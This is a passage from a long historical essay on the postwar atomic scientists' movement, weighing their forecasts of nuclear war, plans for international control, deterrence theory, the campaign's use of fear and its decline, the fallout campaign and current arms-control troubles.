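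The taboo may not be very strong among the public. In an experiment Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 percent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Answering a survey is very different from ordering an attack, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that public revulsion alone holds leaders back.

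Even if protest and taboo did reduce the danger, this defense of the scientists only partly succeeds. Urey's colleagues and Snow had said that international control or a restriction of arms would prevent disaster. Governments did little of either before 1970, and there was no war. They took other precautions, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963 and coded locks on American weapons in Europe. The locks owed a good deal to classified studies of accidents, which government analysts had started before Snow's speech. Warnings like Snow's may have made such steps easier to approve. That helps his reputation as a campaigner, but he had claimed that disaster was certain without real restrictions, and it did not happen.

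### What generals and strategists expected

Some American strategists were as pessimistic as the scientists. Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) summarizes a study by the historian Matthew Connelly and nine students, which found that many strategists thought a Soviet attack almost inevitable. After the Soviet test of 1949, intelligence officers tried to work out the "moment of maximum danger", when the Soviet Union would feel strong enough to strike. The Korean War made them move the date much closer. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, put it only eight months away, and he and others talked of attacking first.

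These officials had secret intelligence, staffs and budgets, but their forecasts were no more accurate than Urey's. Urey thought the bomb itself would make war inevitable, while they thought Communist ideology would. When the Soviet archives opened, historians found no plans for a surprise attack on the United States. Soviet planners had made the same mistake, assuming that the Americans would be the aggressors.

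Connelly and his students conclude that imagining nuclear war in such detail helped keep the Cold War from becoming an open war. In 1953 Eisenhower had three teams argue for different long-term strategies, listened to them for a day, and largely ruled out starting a war. In a war game about Berlin during the Kennedy administration, the American players found that they weren't willing to fight over the city. One of them wrote, "It's very hard to get a war started."

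This is another argument that the forecasts were self-defeating, this time because they influenced officials, and the evidence for it is somewhat better than for the argument about public protest. Eisenhower heard the forecasts and changed course soon afterward. But the same exercises also produced forecasts that served the interests of the people making them. The Strategic Air Command's simulations found weaknesses in the Navy's carriers and submarines, which strengthened the case for more bombers. The study concedes that such forecasting helped create a huge arsenal on hair-trigger alert. Most of the near misses came from that arsenal.

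### Recent estimates

Experts today usually give much lower odds than Snow or Rabinowitch did, and they specify a time period. In October 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. At a steady annual risk of 0.25 percent, the chance of getting through the last 77 years without such a catastrophe would have been 82 percent.

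In survey results from early 2025 by the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, 48 percent of several hundred strategists and forecasters expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. This sounds far more alarming than the previous survey, but the two asked about very different events, and one small bomb on a battlefield would count in the Atlantic Council's. The 48 percent is also the share of people who expected nuclear use, not the probability they gave it. If everyone thought the chance was close to one half, about half would say yes.

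Both surveys came before the last American-Russian arms treaty expired in February 2026, and the experts may well be more worried now. Even if they tripled their estimate, the annual probability would still be under 1 percent, which is too low for 77 years without nuclear war to refute.

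## World government as the only alternative to destruction

Most of the scientists who called war inevitable also offered an escape from it, which was for nations to give up part of their sovereignty. The title *One World or None* reduced this advice to a choice between two outcomes. Nobody set out the whole argument in exactly this form, but it ran roughly as follows:

1. No country can keep the bomb to itself.
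2. No defense can protect cities from it.
3. Rival nations that have the bomb will sooner or later fight each other.
4. They will use their bombs, and the war will destroy civilization.
5. Only an authority above the nations can stop them from fighting.
6. Mankind must therefore create such an authority or perish.

The American monopoly lasted four years, and no defense can yet save cities from a large attack, so both technical premises held. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had already given these premises as reasons for seeking international control. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from that declaration in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, though they thought many people still doubted that the monopoly would end.

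The premise that rivals will eventually fight is still undecided, though the versions that set a deadline, such as Snow's, were wrong. Nobody has tested the claim that the war would destroy civilization. It was too strong for the handful of bombs that existed in 1946, but became much more plausible once there were tens of thousands. Einstein didn't believe it in 1945, a year before the committee he chaired announced that war would certainly destroy civilization. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that even if an atomic war killed two-thirds of mankind, enough people and books would remain to rebuild civilization.

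The weakest premise was that only a higher authority could prevent war. The world has gone eighty-one years without such an authority or a nuclear war. A defender of the premise can answer that the war may still come, but this concedes that something else has prevented it for a lifetime, which those making the argument in 1946 thought impossible. They also assumed that a world government would bring peace, but the American states went to war with each other in 1861 despite having a common government.

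### The plans

Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and commit their armed forces to it. In *One World or None* he called for a supranational army. By 1947 he was willing to start without the Soviet Union, as long as it could join later. In November of that year, four leading Soviet scientists attacked the idea as a cover for American domination. Einstein did not intend that, but a government that covered most of the industrial world except the Soviet Union would have looked much like a hostile alliance to Soviet leaders.

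Szilard's plan was narrower and focused on detecting violations. He described it in the March 1945 memorandum that the *Bulletin* later printed beside his *Letter to Stalin*. If countries kept atomic power plants on their own territory, foreign agents would need to travel freely in the Soviet Union, enter any factory and secretly employ Soviet citizens as informants. After the First World War, many Germans had been willing to tell the Allies about breaches of the disarmament terms, but Germany used its espionage law to try those who did and gave them heavy sentences. Szilard therefore wanted guarantees of safety for scientists and engineers who reported violations, and for their families.

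He also saw that the Soviet Union would demand the same rights in America, and he wondered whether Congress would agree. A much simpler system was possible if every country gave up atomic power, because inspectors would then need to do little more than track uranium ore. Szilard thought the United States should approach the Soviet Union immediately after demonstrating the bomb and complete an agreement before the 1948 presidential election.

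The most detailed plan came from a board of five consultants to the State Department. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired it, and Oppenheimer supplied most of the physics. The others were executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. They worked almost full time for more than seven weeks and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. At first they expected only to list alternatives, but a month later all five agreed on the essentials of a plan. People usually call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report, because Dean Acheson led the committee that sent it to the Secretary of State.

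The consultants thought inspection by international police would be hopeless if countries ran their own atomic plants. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb, leaving safe activities to countries and companies. Any national uranium plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove that its owners wanted a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its soil would alert the others without gaining a decisive lead.

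The plan would take effect in stages, starting with raw materials and ending with explosives. Acheson's committee stressed that the United States wouldn't have to stop making bombs when the authority opened, only at some later stage. The committee also estimated that revealing enough information to discuss the plan might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build atomic weapons in five years, though it seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast. Groves was one of the signatories, less than four months after he had told senators that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years.

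### Why the negotiations failed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the authority but added punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He presented this version on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and discuss controls afterward. Under his proposal, the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

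Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The United States, under Gromyko's, would destroy its bombs in return for a promise. That December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The commission reported in May 1948 that it was deadlocked.

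Baruch's demand about the veto and the American bomb tests at Bikini in July 1946 made agreement harder. But a more lenient offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had made the bomb his government's first priority ten months before Baruch spoke, and he was very unlikely to let foreigners into every Soviet factory.

*The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) had described the difficulty that February. Frederick Dunn, who directed their institute at Yale, wrote in the introduction that nobody could impose control on the great powers, so they would have to accept it voluntarily. But the more countries kept such an agreement, the more a secret violator would gain. Bernard Brodie, the editor, added that the Soviet Union and France had little reason to accept limits until they had as many bombs as the United States and the same ability to make them.

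Dunn thought physicists tended to expect mechanical answers to political problems because they were used to them in their own field. He thought it mattered more that a disarmament scheme fit the balance of power than that it was ingenious. His example was the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which critics had recently complained that countries observed too well. The first treaties limiting long-range nuclear weapons came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, which is roughly what Dunn and Brodie would have expected.

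### The forecast from Yale

Brodie agreed with the scientists about defense and secrecy. In the same draft he predicted that countries other than Britain and Canada would be making bombs in quantity within five to ten years, which was about right for the Soviet Union. Unlike the scientists, he concluded that if a country could be sure of striking back after an attack, the attacker would lose its own cities even if it won the war, and so would have good reason not to start one. Armed forces had existed mainly to win wars, but Brodie thought their main purpose now had to be preventing them. This would work only if the forces needed for retaliation could survive the first attack.

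| Question | *One World or None* and its allies | The Yale group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the powers soon agree on control? | They had to | Not before the Soviet Union drew level | Deadlock in 1948, first limits in 1972 |
| Would countries with the bomb fight each other? | Sooner or later, unless something controlled them | Fear of retaliation could prevent it | No all-out war, but limited fighting in 1969, 1999 and 2025 |
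| Which countries would matter most? | A crowd of wary nations | The United States and the Soviet Union | Those two until about 1990 |

The Yale group did better on every point, though partly because it claimed less. Brodie argued that retaliation *could* keep the peace, which a war would not have refuted. If we read him as giving a 70 percent chance of no nuclear war over the next forty years, his Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.90 for someone who gave war a 95 percent chance.

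This doesn't show that deterrence caused the peace. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the United States and the Soviet Union would have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons, because they remembered the second and were fairly satisfied with what they had. Suppose the chance of peace from 1949 until now was 90 percent if deterrence works as Brodie thought, and 80 percent if Mueller is right. The peace would then favor Brodie's view by only 9 to 8, which is almost no evidence. Luck may also have played a part. Europe's great powers avoided war with each other from 1871 to 1914 without nuclear weapons, and people who credited their alliances for that peace were mistaken.

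Comparing countries before and after they got the bomb is somewhat more informative. India and Pakistan fought large wars in 1965 and 1971. Since both tested weapons in 1998, they have fought several times, notably in 1999 and 2025, but on a smaller scale. Karim Haggag, the director of SIPRI, thinks the latest conflict challenges the logic of deterrence. It does challenge the idea that countries with the bomb won't attack each other at all, but it is compatible with the narrower idea that they stop well short of all-out war. But two countries are a very small sample, and many old enemies, such as France and Germany, stopped fighting without nuclear deterrence between them.

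### Oelrich's reassessment

When Ivan Oelrich reread *One World or None* in 2007 for the Federation of American Scientists, he preferred its technical essays to its political ones. He thought Eugene Wigner's explanation of the bomb was as good as any since, and that Gale Young's principles for nuclear power still held, although the world had only four reactors when Young wrote. But the United Nations still had no army ready to deploy, and after the experience with Iran, North Korea and the Soviet Union, he considered Szilard's idea of inspection by scientists naive. He thought that world government was unnecessary for dealing with nuclear dangers and that few people wanted it for any other reason.

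He called the failure to foresee the Cold War the book's one great weakness. The book pictured something like Europe before 1914, with several nervous powers and shifting alliances, so it put less trust in deterrence than it might have in a contest between two powers. The number of powers matters because two countries make only one pair of possible enemies, while the nine that now have nuclear weapons make 36, though most of those pairs have no quarrel.

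Oelrich's criticism of the book is fair, but it doesn't apply to everything its contributors wrote. Szilard's 1945 memorandum was almost entirely about a race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the month before *One World or None* appeared, Arnold Wolfers, one of Brodie's colleagues, published a whole chapter on relations between the two countries. The scientists could therefore have included a forecast of this race in the book. Perhaps they left it out because they were asking Americans to treat the Soviet Union as a partner. Oelrich also thought that the world of 2007 had come to resemble the one the scientists had imagined, and it resembles it more closely now that China is building up its forces.

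### What lay between one world and none

Governments eventually created much of what the slogan left out. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants, but it doesn't own them, as the authority Lilienthal proposed would have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits all its members except the five early nuclear powers to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection. In return, the five promised to work toward disarmament. Brodie's remark about parity doesn't explain this treaty, since well over a hundred countries accepted permanent inferiority in nuclear weapons.

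Inspection worked better than Oelrich's comment suggests. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside an American one in Utah. Szilard had wanted a similar arrangement forty years earlier, but one that covered far more. But nobody solved the problem of protecting informants. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's weapons program to a British newspaper in 1986, spent eighteen years in prison.

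Inspectors also missed a weapons program that Iraq hid from them in the 1980s, partly at a site they visited regularly. Dunn had warned of this weakness in 1946. The nearest precedent he could find was international narcotics control, which exposed some smugglers but hardly worked when a government was behind the violation.

In 2026 all three arrangements are in poor condition. New START, the last American-Russian arms treaty, expired in February. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington had held out for a better agreement that included China.

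The leaders of the three countries met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball points out that the same countries made a stronger statement in 2022 and have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. They still have no negotiations under way. Kimball wants them to freeze the size of their forces while they work out something more lasting. A freeze is well short of disarmament and doesn't require any country to give up sovereignty.

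The Non-Proliferation Treaty is somewhat stronger than the headlines imply. In May its members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at their review conference. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran would not accept. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional dispute. The members generally still support the treaty, and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal.

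The loss of inspections in Iran is more serious. American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that inspectors haven't been able to verify the uranium since the strikes and don't know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The only site they inspected last quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

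### From world government to preventive war

A person who believed that war was certain without world government, and that the Soviet Union would never agree to one, could conclude that America should impose it by force while it alone had the bomb. Let $E$ be the number of people an early war would kill, $L$ the number a later one would kill, $p$ the chance of the later war if nobody acts, and $r$ the chance of it that remains after the early war. The early war saves lives on average only if

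$$E < (p - r)L$$

Calling war inevitable sets $p$ at its maximum of 1, which makes an early war look worthwhile. But the scientists also said that there was no secret to building the bomb. If so, $r$ stays high, because a defeated country could start a new bomb program, and so could any other country. To keep $r$ low, the victor would have to police the whole world indefinitely.

In 1946 Urey extended this reasoning in the first issue of the magazine *Air Affairs*, writing that the United States might have to wage a deliberate war of world conquest to stop other nations from developing and using atomic weapons. This account comes from *An Open Letter to Dr. Harold C. Urey* (1946), which his critics sent from Los Angeles that August, and it may leave out qualifications. The critics were shocked partly because Urey appeared to have endorsed Einstein's appeal for a "new type of thinking" only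 three months earlier.

Between 1945 and 1948 Russell argued several times that the Western powers should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, and be ready to fight if it refused. He expected Stalin to give in. After a talk at a London school in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and he protested that they had misrepresented him. For some years he denied ever having favored such a policy, but he admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview, adding that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. His defenders are right that a conditional threat is different from a plan to attack, but Stalin was secretly building a bomb at full speed and would probably have refused, and Russell's policy would then have required a war.

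Szilard accepted much of the same gloomy argument but rejected preventive war. In 1945 he had called it the greatest danger of an arms race, and according to a 1947 *Bulletin* editorial, he refused to consider it morally justifiable, even to avoid a worse war later. He also understood that talk of inevitability could bring war about. If Americans came to believe that a law of history made war certain, he wrote, people working for peace would feel that they were only delaying a war that would be "all the more terrible the later it comes".

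Yet Szilard's own plan relied on force in one respect. He thought a small country's attempt to build a bomb would matter little, because others could stop it at once with tanks and airplanes. The strikes on Iran partly tested that belief. They wrecked the plants, but a year and a half later nobody outside Iran can verify where the enriched uranium is.

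## What happened to the scientists' public standing

The atomic scientists never got the international control that they had called the only alternative to destruction, and by 1950 their movement had lost most of its influence on the press and Congress. Wrong forecasts can't be the main reason, because the Soviet bomb, whose date they had predicted most often, arrived in 1949, roughly when they had expected it, and the forecasts that failed most clearly, such as Snow's, came later. The failed forecasts did more harm decades afterward, when writers began to cite them against new warnings.

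### What people believed in 1946

Scientists came out of the war with great prestige. In March 1946 *Time* called *One World or None* a "calm, hair-raising warning" and recommended it to Americans who would like to die a natural death. That June and August, before and after the bomb tests at Bikini, interviewers asked Americans about the bomb, and Eberhart (1947) described the results in the *Bulletin*. Ninety-eight percent had heard of the bomb. The scientists wanted to put the United Nations in charge of atomic energy, but a third of the people interviewed couldn't say what it was for, even in terms as general as "to work for peace".

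| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How soon could other countries make the bomb? | About a quarter didn't know; 2 percent answered never; 5 percent answered ten years or "a long time"; most of the rest thought fairly soon |
| Could the United States develop a defense? | A third had no opinion; a quarter answered no; well over a third expected one before any other country had the bomb |
| Are you worried? | Half not at all, many others very little; a quarter admitted to it |
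| Should the United Nations control the bomb? | Overwhelmingly no |

Most people had accepted that the American monopoly would be short, but not that there was no defense against the bomb. Even relatively well-informed people often expected a defense, partly because they trusted scientists. They argued that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defense against it. Eberhart called this an "immense faith in American science".

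According to Drueding, the movement had assumed that any reasonable person who knew all the facts would share its political conclusions. The interviews count against this. Most opponents of UN control had just told the interviewer that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon, and many saw no connection between that expectation and their opposition. They thought of control as giving the secret away.

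### Fear as a tool

Boyer argues that the scientists deliberately used fear, and that this fear later increased support for more weapons. Hiroshima had already frightened Americans, and the activists set out to strengthen and prolong that fear in the hope that people would demand the abolition of atomic weapons. But when the talks on control failed and the Soviet Union became the enemy, many frightened people concluded that they would be safer if the United States had more and bigger bombs than anyone else. Boyer considers this the movement's main long-term effect, more important than any policy it proposed.

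There is plenty of evidence that the scientists frightened the public deliberately. In January 1946 Urey began an article in *Collier's* with "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one of the group's speakers to "scare them a little" and add some scientific background. A Chicago radio program described an imaginary atomic attack after which troops closed the city and let nobody return. A 1947 article in *Reader's Digest* described an imaginary radioactive mist that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing. An editor there asked Oppenheimer to help with a similar article. The editor wanted to make it as sensational as facts "which are true or which could be true" would allow.

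Boyer accepts that the scientists had the highest motives. They almost always ended by calling for international control, and they thought any method of winning support for it was justified because they were certain that nothing else could save mankind. He wrote the essay in the 1980s, after a speech by the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott reminded him of the sermons on hell he heard as a boy. He supported the nuclear freeze campaign and meant the essay as a warning to his own side.

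Gallup polls fit his account fairly well. According to Time, the share of Americans who thought developing the bomb had been a good idea was 69 percent in September 1945 and later fell to 55 percent. Over a similar period, the share who wanted to keep making bombs rose from 61 to 70 percent. So in the later poll, at least 15 percent must have wanted more bombs without thinking that developing the bomb had been a good idea.

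Eberhart's interviews fit Boyer's argument less well. Only a quarter of the people interviewed admitted to being worried, even though the campaign was at its height. One man said he had no reason to worry about the bomb because he picked apples for a dollar a bushel and had everything he needed. The wish to keep the bomb in American hands was already overwhelming in the summer of 1946, so later waves of fear can't have created it. Soviet behavior would probably have turned Americans toward a bigger arsenal even without the scientists' campaign. To show that the campaign made a difference, we would need to know whether, among people who distrusted the Soviet Union equally, those who had heard more of the campaign were more likely to support the hydrogen bomb. Boyer doesn't make this comparison, and he writes only that the effect was "probably" to increase support for stockpiling.

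A milder version of his thesis has better support. Eberhart found that many people took comfort from the bomb's power, because they believed no government would dare to start a war in which someone might use it. Brodie had reached the same conclusion at Yale that year. Whether or not vivid descriptions of atomic war frightened these people, the descriptions gave them a reason to trust in the threat of retaliation, and so to keep the bombs.

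### The critics and Rabinowitch's verdict

Several people warned the scientists at the time against relying on fear. Bohr wanted them to talk more about what nations could achieve by cooperating. Harry Emerson Fosdick, a well-known New York minister, preached that nobody was "ever yet frightened into real brotherhood or peace". The cultural critic Lewis Mumford thought the public would stop listening. "The louder they shout to us, the more inaudible their voices become," he wrote in 1946.

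David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that Americans had lived for two years on "horror stories" and called fear "an unreliable ally". As Boyer notes, he also had tactical reasons for stressing the benefits of atomic energy. But he repeated the criticism in 1950, after he had left the commission. Four atomic scientists had discussed on the radio how hydrogen bombs might poison the whole world with radioactivity. In a speech reported in Time's *Cult of Doom*, Lilienthal replied that such talk would not frighten Russia's rulers and would only make Americans feel helpless.

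Elmer Davis was glad that the bomb had made scientists think as citizens, he wrote in "No World, If Necessary" (*Saturday Review of Literature*, 30 March 1946). But he argued that political thinking "requires certain disciplines of its own", which few of them had mastered. He thought they didn't understand how hard it was to get anything done in a field more complex than nuclear science. The *New York Times* had been blunter the previous October, when it said that atomic scientists had no more authority on foreign policy than an "intelligent doctor or carpenter".

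Drueding objects that Davis was disqualifying the scientists rather than answering them, and that he had no solution of his own. She is right, and the intelligence officers and strategists who had political training were no better than the scientists at forecasting war. But the scientists' political forecasts turned out much worse than their technical ones, as Davis would have expected. Later evidence from proliferation experts also supports him, since those who had studied the countries concerned outperformed clever generalists.

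Some scientists came to agree with him. In May 1947 Oppenheimer wrote to William Higinbotham, a leader of the Federation of American Scientists, that its members should stop acting as "prophets of doom coming out of the desert" and behave as specialists. A year later, four members of its sister organization for public education proposed sorting every public statement into scientific facts, policies on which people disagreed, and personal opinions. This would have improved on the six statements, which presented all three as facts.

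Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report and still edited the *Bulletin*, gave the harshest verdict. In a January 1951 editorial he judged the campaign worse than a failure, because it had encouraged the reliance on atomic weapons that it was meant to prevent. He called the public "half-educated" because it had learned how terrible the bomb was, but not that negotiation was the best way out. Scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational, he wrote, and had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

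Rabinowitch's opinion carries weight because he knew the movement from the inside and was criticizing his own work. But he was writing while Chinese troops were driving the Americans back in Korea and some Americans were calling for the atomic bomb to be used. He had seen support for atomic weapons rise, but that doesn't mean he knew why.

### Why the movement declined

The Federation ran short of money early. By September 1946 it owed $10,000, though it had spent only about $23,000 in the first eight months of the year. The Emergency Committee raised nearly $100,000 from its first appeal, but it would have lost its tax exemption if it had given any of that to the Federation, which lobbied Congress.

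The Emergency Committee stopped raising funds in June 1948. Its fundraiser, Harold Oram, had explained the reasons in a memo the month before. He believed the committee had the financial support of at least 15,000 Americans, but its members no longer agreed on what to advocate. Only eight of the twelve had signed its latest statement. Some scientists wanted a full world government, others wanted to be patient with the United Nations, and Urey was considering an alliance against totalitarian countries. Outside the movement, Teller argued that if control was impossible, scientists had a duty to prepare the country for war. The committee dissolved in September 1951.

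Oram's memo is good evidence that disbelief in the forecasts had not driven the donors away, although people who had given once might not have given again. It also suggests that several of the usual explanations describe one sequence of events. The Soviet Union refused the American plan, so control failed, and the scientists divided because they had no plan to campaign for. Boyer adds that by 1947 many of them were worn out from speaking and writing and had started to drift away.

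Anticommunist investigations separately damaged the scientists' standing, and they started sooner. In July 1946 the movement's leaders fired Daniel Melcher, who ran its public information office, because they feared he was too close to the Communists. Thirteen of his fourteen staff resigned. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities called the physicist Edward Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", though it had no evidence that he had spied. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that July, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. John Mauchly, a pioneer of electronic computers, lost his clearance in 1950 after someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy. Scientists who depended on government work could see that they might lose their jobs over politics.

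Badash is more hopeful in *Science in the McCarthy Period*. He thinks the persecution taught scientists how to act in public. In 1952 a committee under Weisskopf collected about sixty cases of foreign scientists whose visas the government had refused or delayed, and estimated that this happened to about half of those who applied. The Federation publicized the findings, and several international congresses moved out of the United States. An outcry also forced the State Department to give Pauling a passport and create an appeals process. Badash admits the victories were few and mostly minor. Still, they show that the Federation remained active after 1950, though it was now mainly defending scientists rather than trying to reorganize the world.

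Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association faced the same deadlock at the United Nations but a much milder purge, and the association lasted until 1959. This is weak evidence that the investigations hurt the American movement, because the British group was also smaller and tried to stay out of politics. Better evidence would be letters from donors explaining why they had stopped giving, or interviews that asked the same people, before and after August 1949, what they remembered of the forecasts and how much they trusted the scientists who had made them. If wrong forecasts had caused the decline, trust should have fallen after a forecast failed, and fallen most for the scientists who had made it, but the decline came too early to fit that pattern.

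### Whether accuracy brought influence

Groves and Compton predicted that the Soviet Union would take much longer to build an atomic bomb than it did, while Szilard and Langmuir came far closer. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949, and within five months President Truman had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb. If accurate forecasts brought influence, Szilard and Langmuir should have gained some after the test. The table also includes Oppenheimer, who, like Groves and Compton, had thought the Soviet bomb was a long way off.

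| | Forecast | Position in January 1950 | Official part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | Far too late | Business executive | None |
| Compton | Too late | University chancellor | None |
| Oppenheimer | Too late | Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee | Advised against a crash program |
| Szilard | Fairly close | Professor in Chicago | None |
| Langmuir | Very close | Researcher at General Electric | None |

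Groves had lost his power before the 1949 Soviet test, when a civilian commission took over his project in 1947, and he left the Army in 1948. Szilard had irritated officials since the war, and his better guess didn't change their minds about him. Langmuir was busy trying to make rain by seeding clouds. Oppenheimer had the most access in 1949, and he kept his position despite his poor guess. Opponents brought up the guess at his security hearing in 1954, but the main charges concerned his left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

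The scientists got some credit in the press. After Truman announced the Soviet test, Time recalled their repeated warnings that "the clock would soon strike twelve" and agreed that there was no "atomic secret". Officials in Washington now accepted the scientists' forecast that other countries could repeat American work, but took it as a reason to hurry to build a hydrogen bomb, a policy that most of the scientists' leaders opposed. Oppenheimer's committee had unanimously recommended against a crash program. On 31 January 1950 Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he approved the American program in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Senator McMahon, the movement's closest ally in Congress four years earlier, was among those who pressed hardest for the new bomb, and Urey supported it too.

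Five cases are too few to measure how accuracy affected influence, and these people differed in many other ways. At most, the cases show that someone could forecast well without gaining influence, or badly without losing it.

In April 1962, Szilard wrote that the chances of getting through the next ten years without war were "slim". That same year, Teller expected that the human race would "still be here" at the end of the century and beyond. Teller was right, but many physicists never forgave him for testifying against Oppenheimer. The lobbying group Szilard founded in 1962, now called the Council for a Livable World, still exists, although his forecast was wrong.

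Both forecasts appear in *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, a 1962 essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine by a historian at Strategic Air Command headquarters. He argued that scientists' political judgment was no better than anyone else's, and his main example was Bethe. In August 1960 Bethe had written that the Soviet negotiators at the test-ban talks were sincere and would not cheat on a treaty. A year later the Soviet Union broke the informal pause in testing. This was embarrassing, but Bethe's forecast was about a signed treaty, and no treaty had been signed. Bethe remained one of the country's most respected advisers on nuclear weapons.

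The government began listening to scientists again after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and Eisenhower brought a committee of science advisers into the White House. The advisers mainly answered technical questions as specialists, much as Oppenheimer had recommended in 1947.

### Fallout and the test ban

The scientists' most successful warning after the war was about fallout. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with more than twice the expected force and dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* reprints a letter from an eyewitness who saw islanders arrive "suffering from various burns and radioactivity". The Atomic Energy Commission announced that the islanders were well and that "there were no burns".

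Officials had made false statements about radiation from the beginning. In September 1945 the reporter Wilfred Burchett described an "atomic plague" that was killing people in Hiroshima whom the blast had not injured, and an American officer told him he had fallen for Japanese propaganda. In 1955 the commission refused to let the geneticist Hermann Muller present a paper in Geneva because it mentioned Hiroshima. He attended anyway, and the audience gave him a standing ovation.

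The scientists' main claim was that bomb tests were putting radioactive material into people's bodies all over the world, and anyone with a laboratory could check it. Strontium 90, a fission product, behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build the strontium into their bones and teeth. In 1958 a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth. They found that children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much strontium 90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

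The harm from fallout was harder to establish. Pauling, who gathered more than 9,000 scientists' signatures against nuclear testing, multiplied a very small risk by the world's population and estimated many thousands of victims. Teller compared the danger to any one person with that of being an ounce overweight. These positions are compatible, since a tiny risk to each of three billion people can still mean many deaths. They disagreed mainly about whether small doses do harm in proportion to their size, which is very hard to measure. Much later, American government researchers estimated that fallout might eventually cause about 11,000 extra cancer deaths in the United States.

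In polls, American support for a test ban was about 20 percent in 1954 and 63 percent in 1957, though the questions may have differed slightly. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all but underground tests. Boyer thinks fear of fallout played a "crucial role". The Cuban missile crisis had also made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on an agreement, and countries could detect each other's explosions in the air without inspections, which had been the usual obstacle. Strontium 90 in American milk peaked at about the time of the treaty and then fell, as the scientists had predicted.

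Fear evidently doesn't always backfire. The campaign against fallout also frightened people, but that danger was already affecting their children, and governments could adopt the remedy without trusting each other much. In 1946 the danger was still in the future, and the proposed remedy was a new world authority.

The success was limited. Parents had worried more about fallout than about the arms race, and many lost interest once the tests went underground. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

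### The Doomsday Clock

Most people today know the atomic scientists for the Doomsday Clock. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it for the June 1947 cover of the *Bulletin*, with midnight standing for catastrophe. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* recounts that she put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye". The editors first moved the hand in 1949.

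| Year | Time to midnight | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet test |
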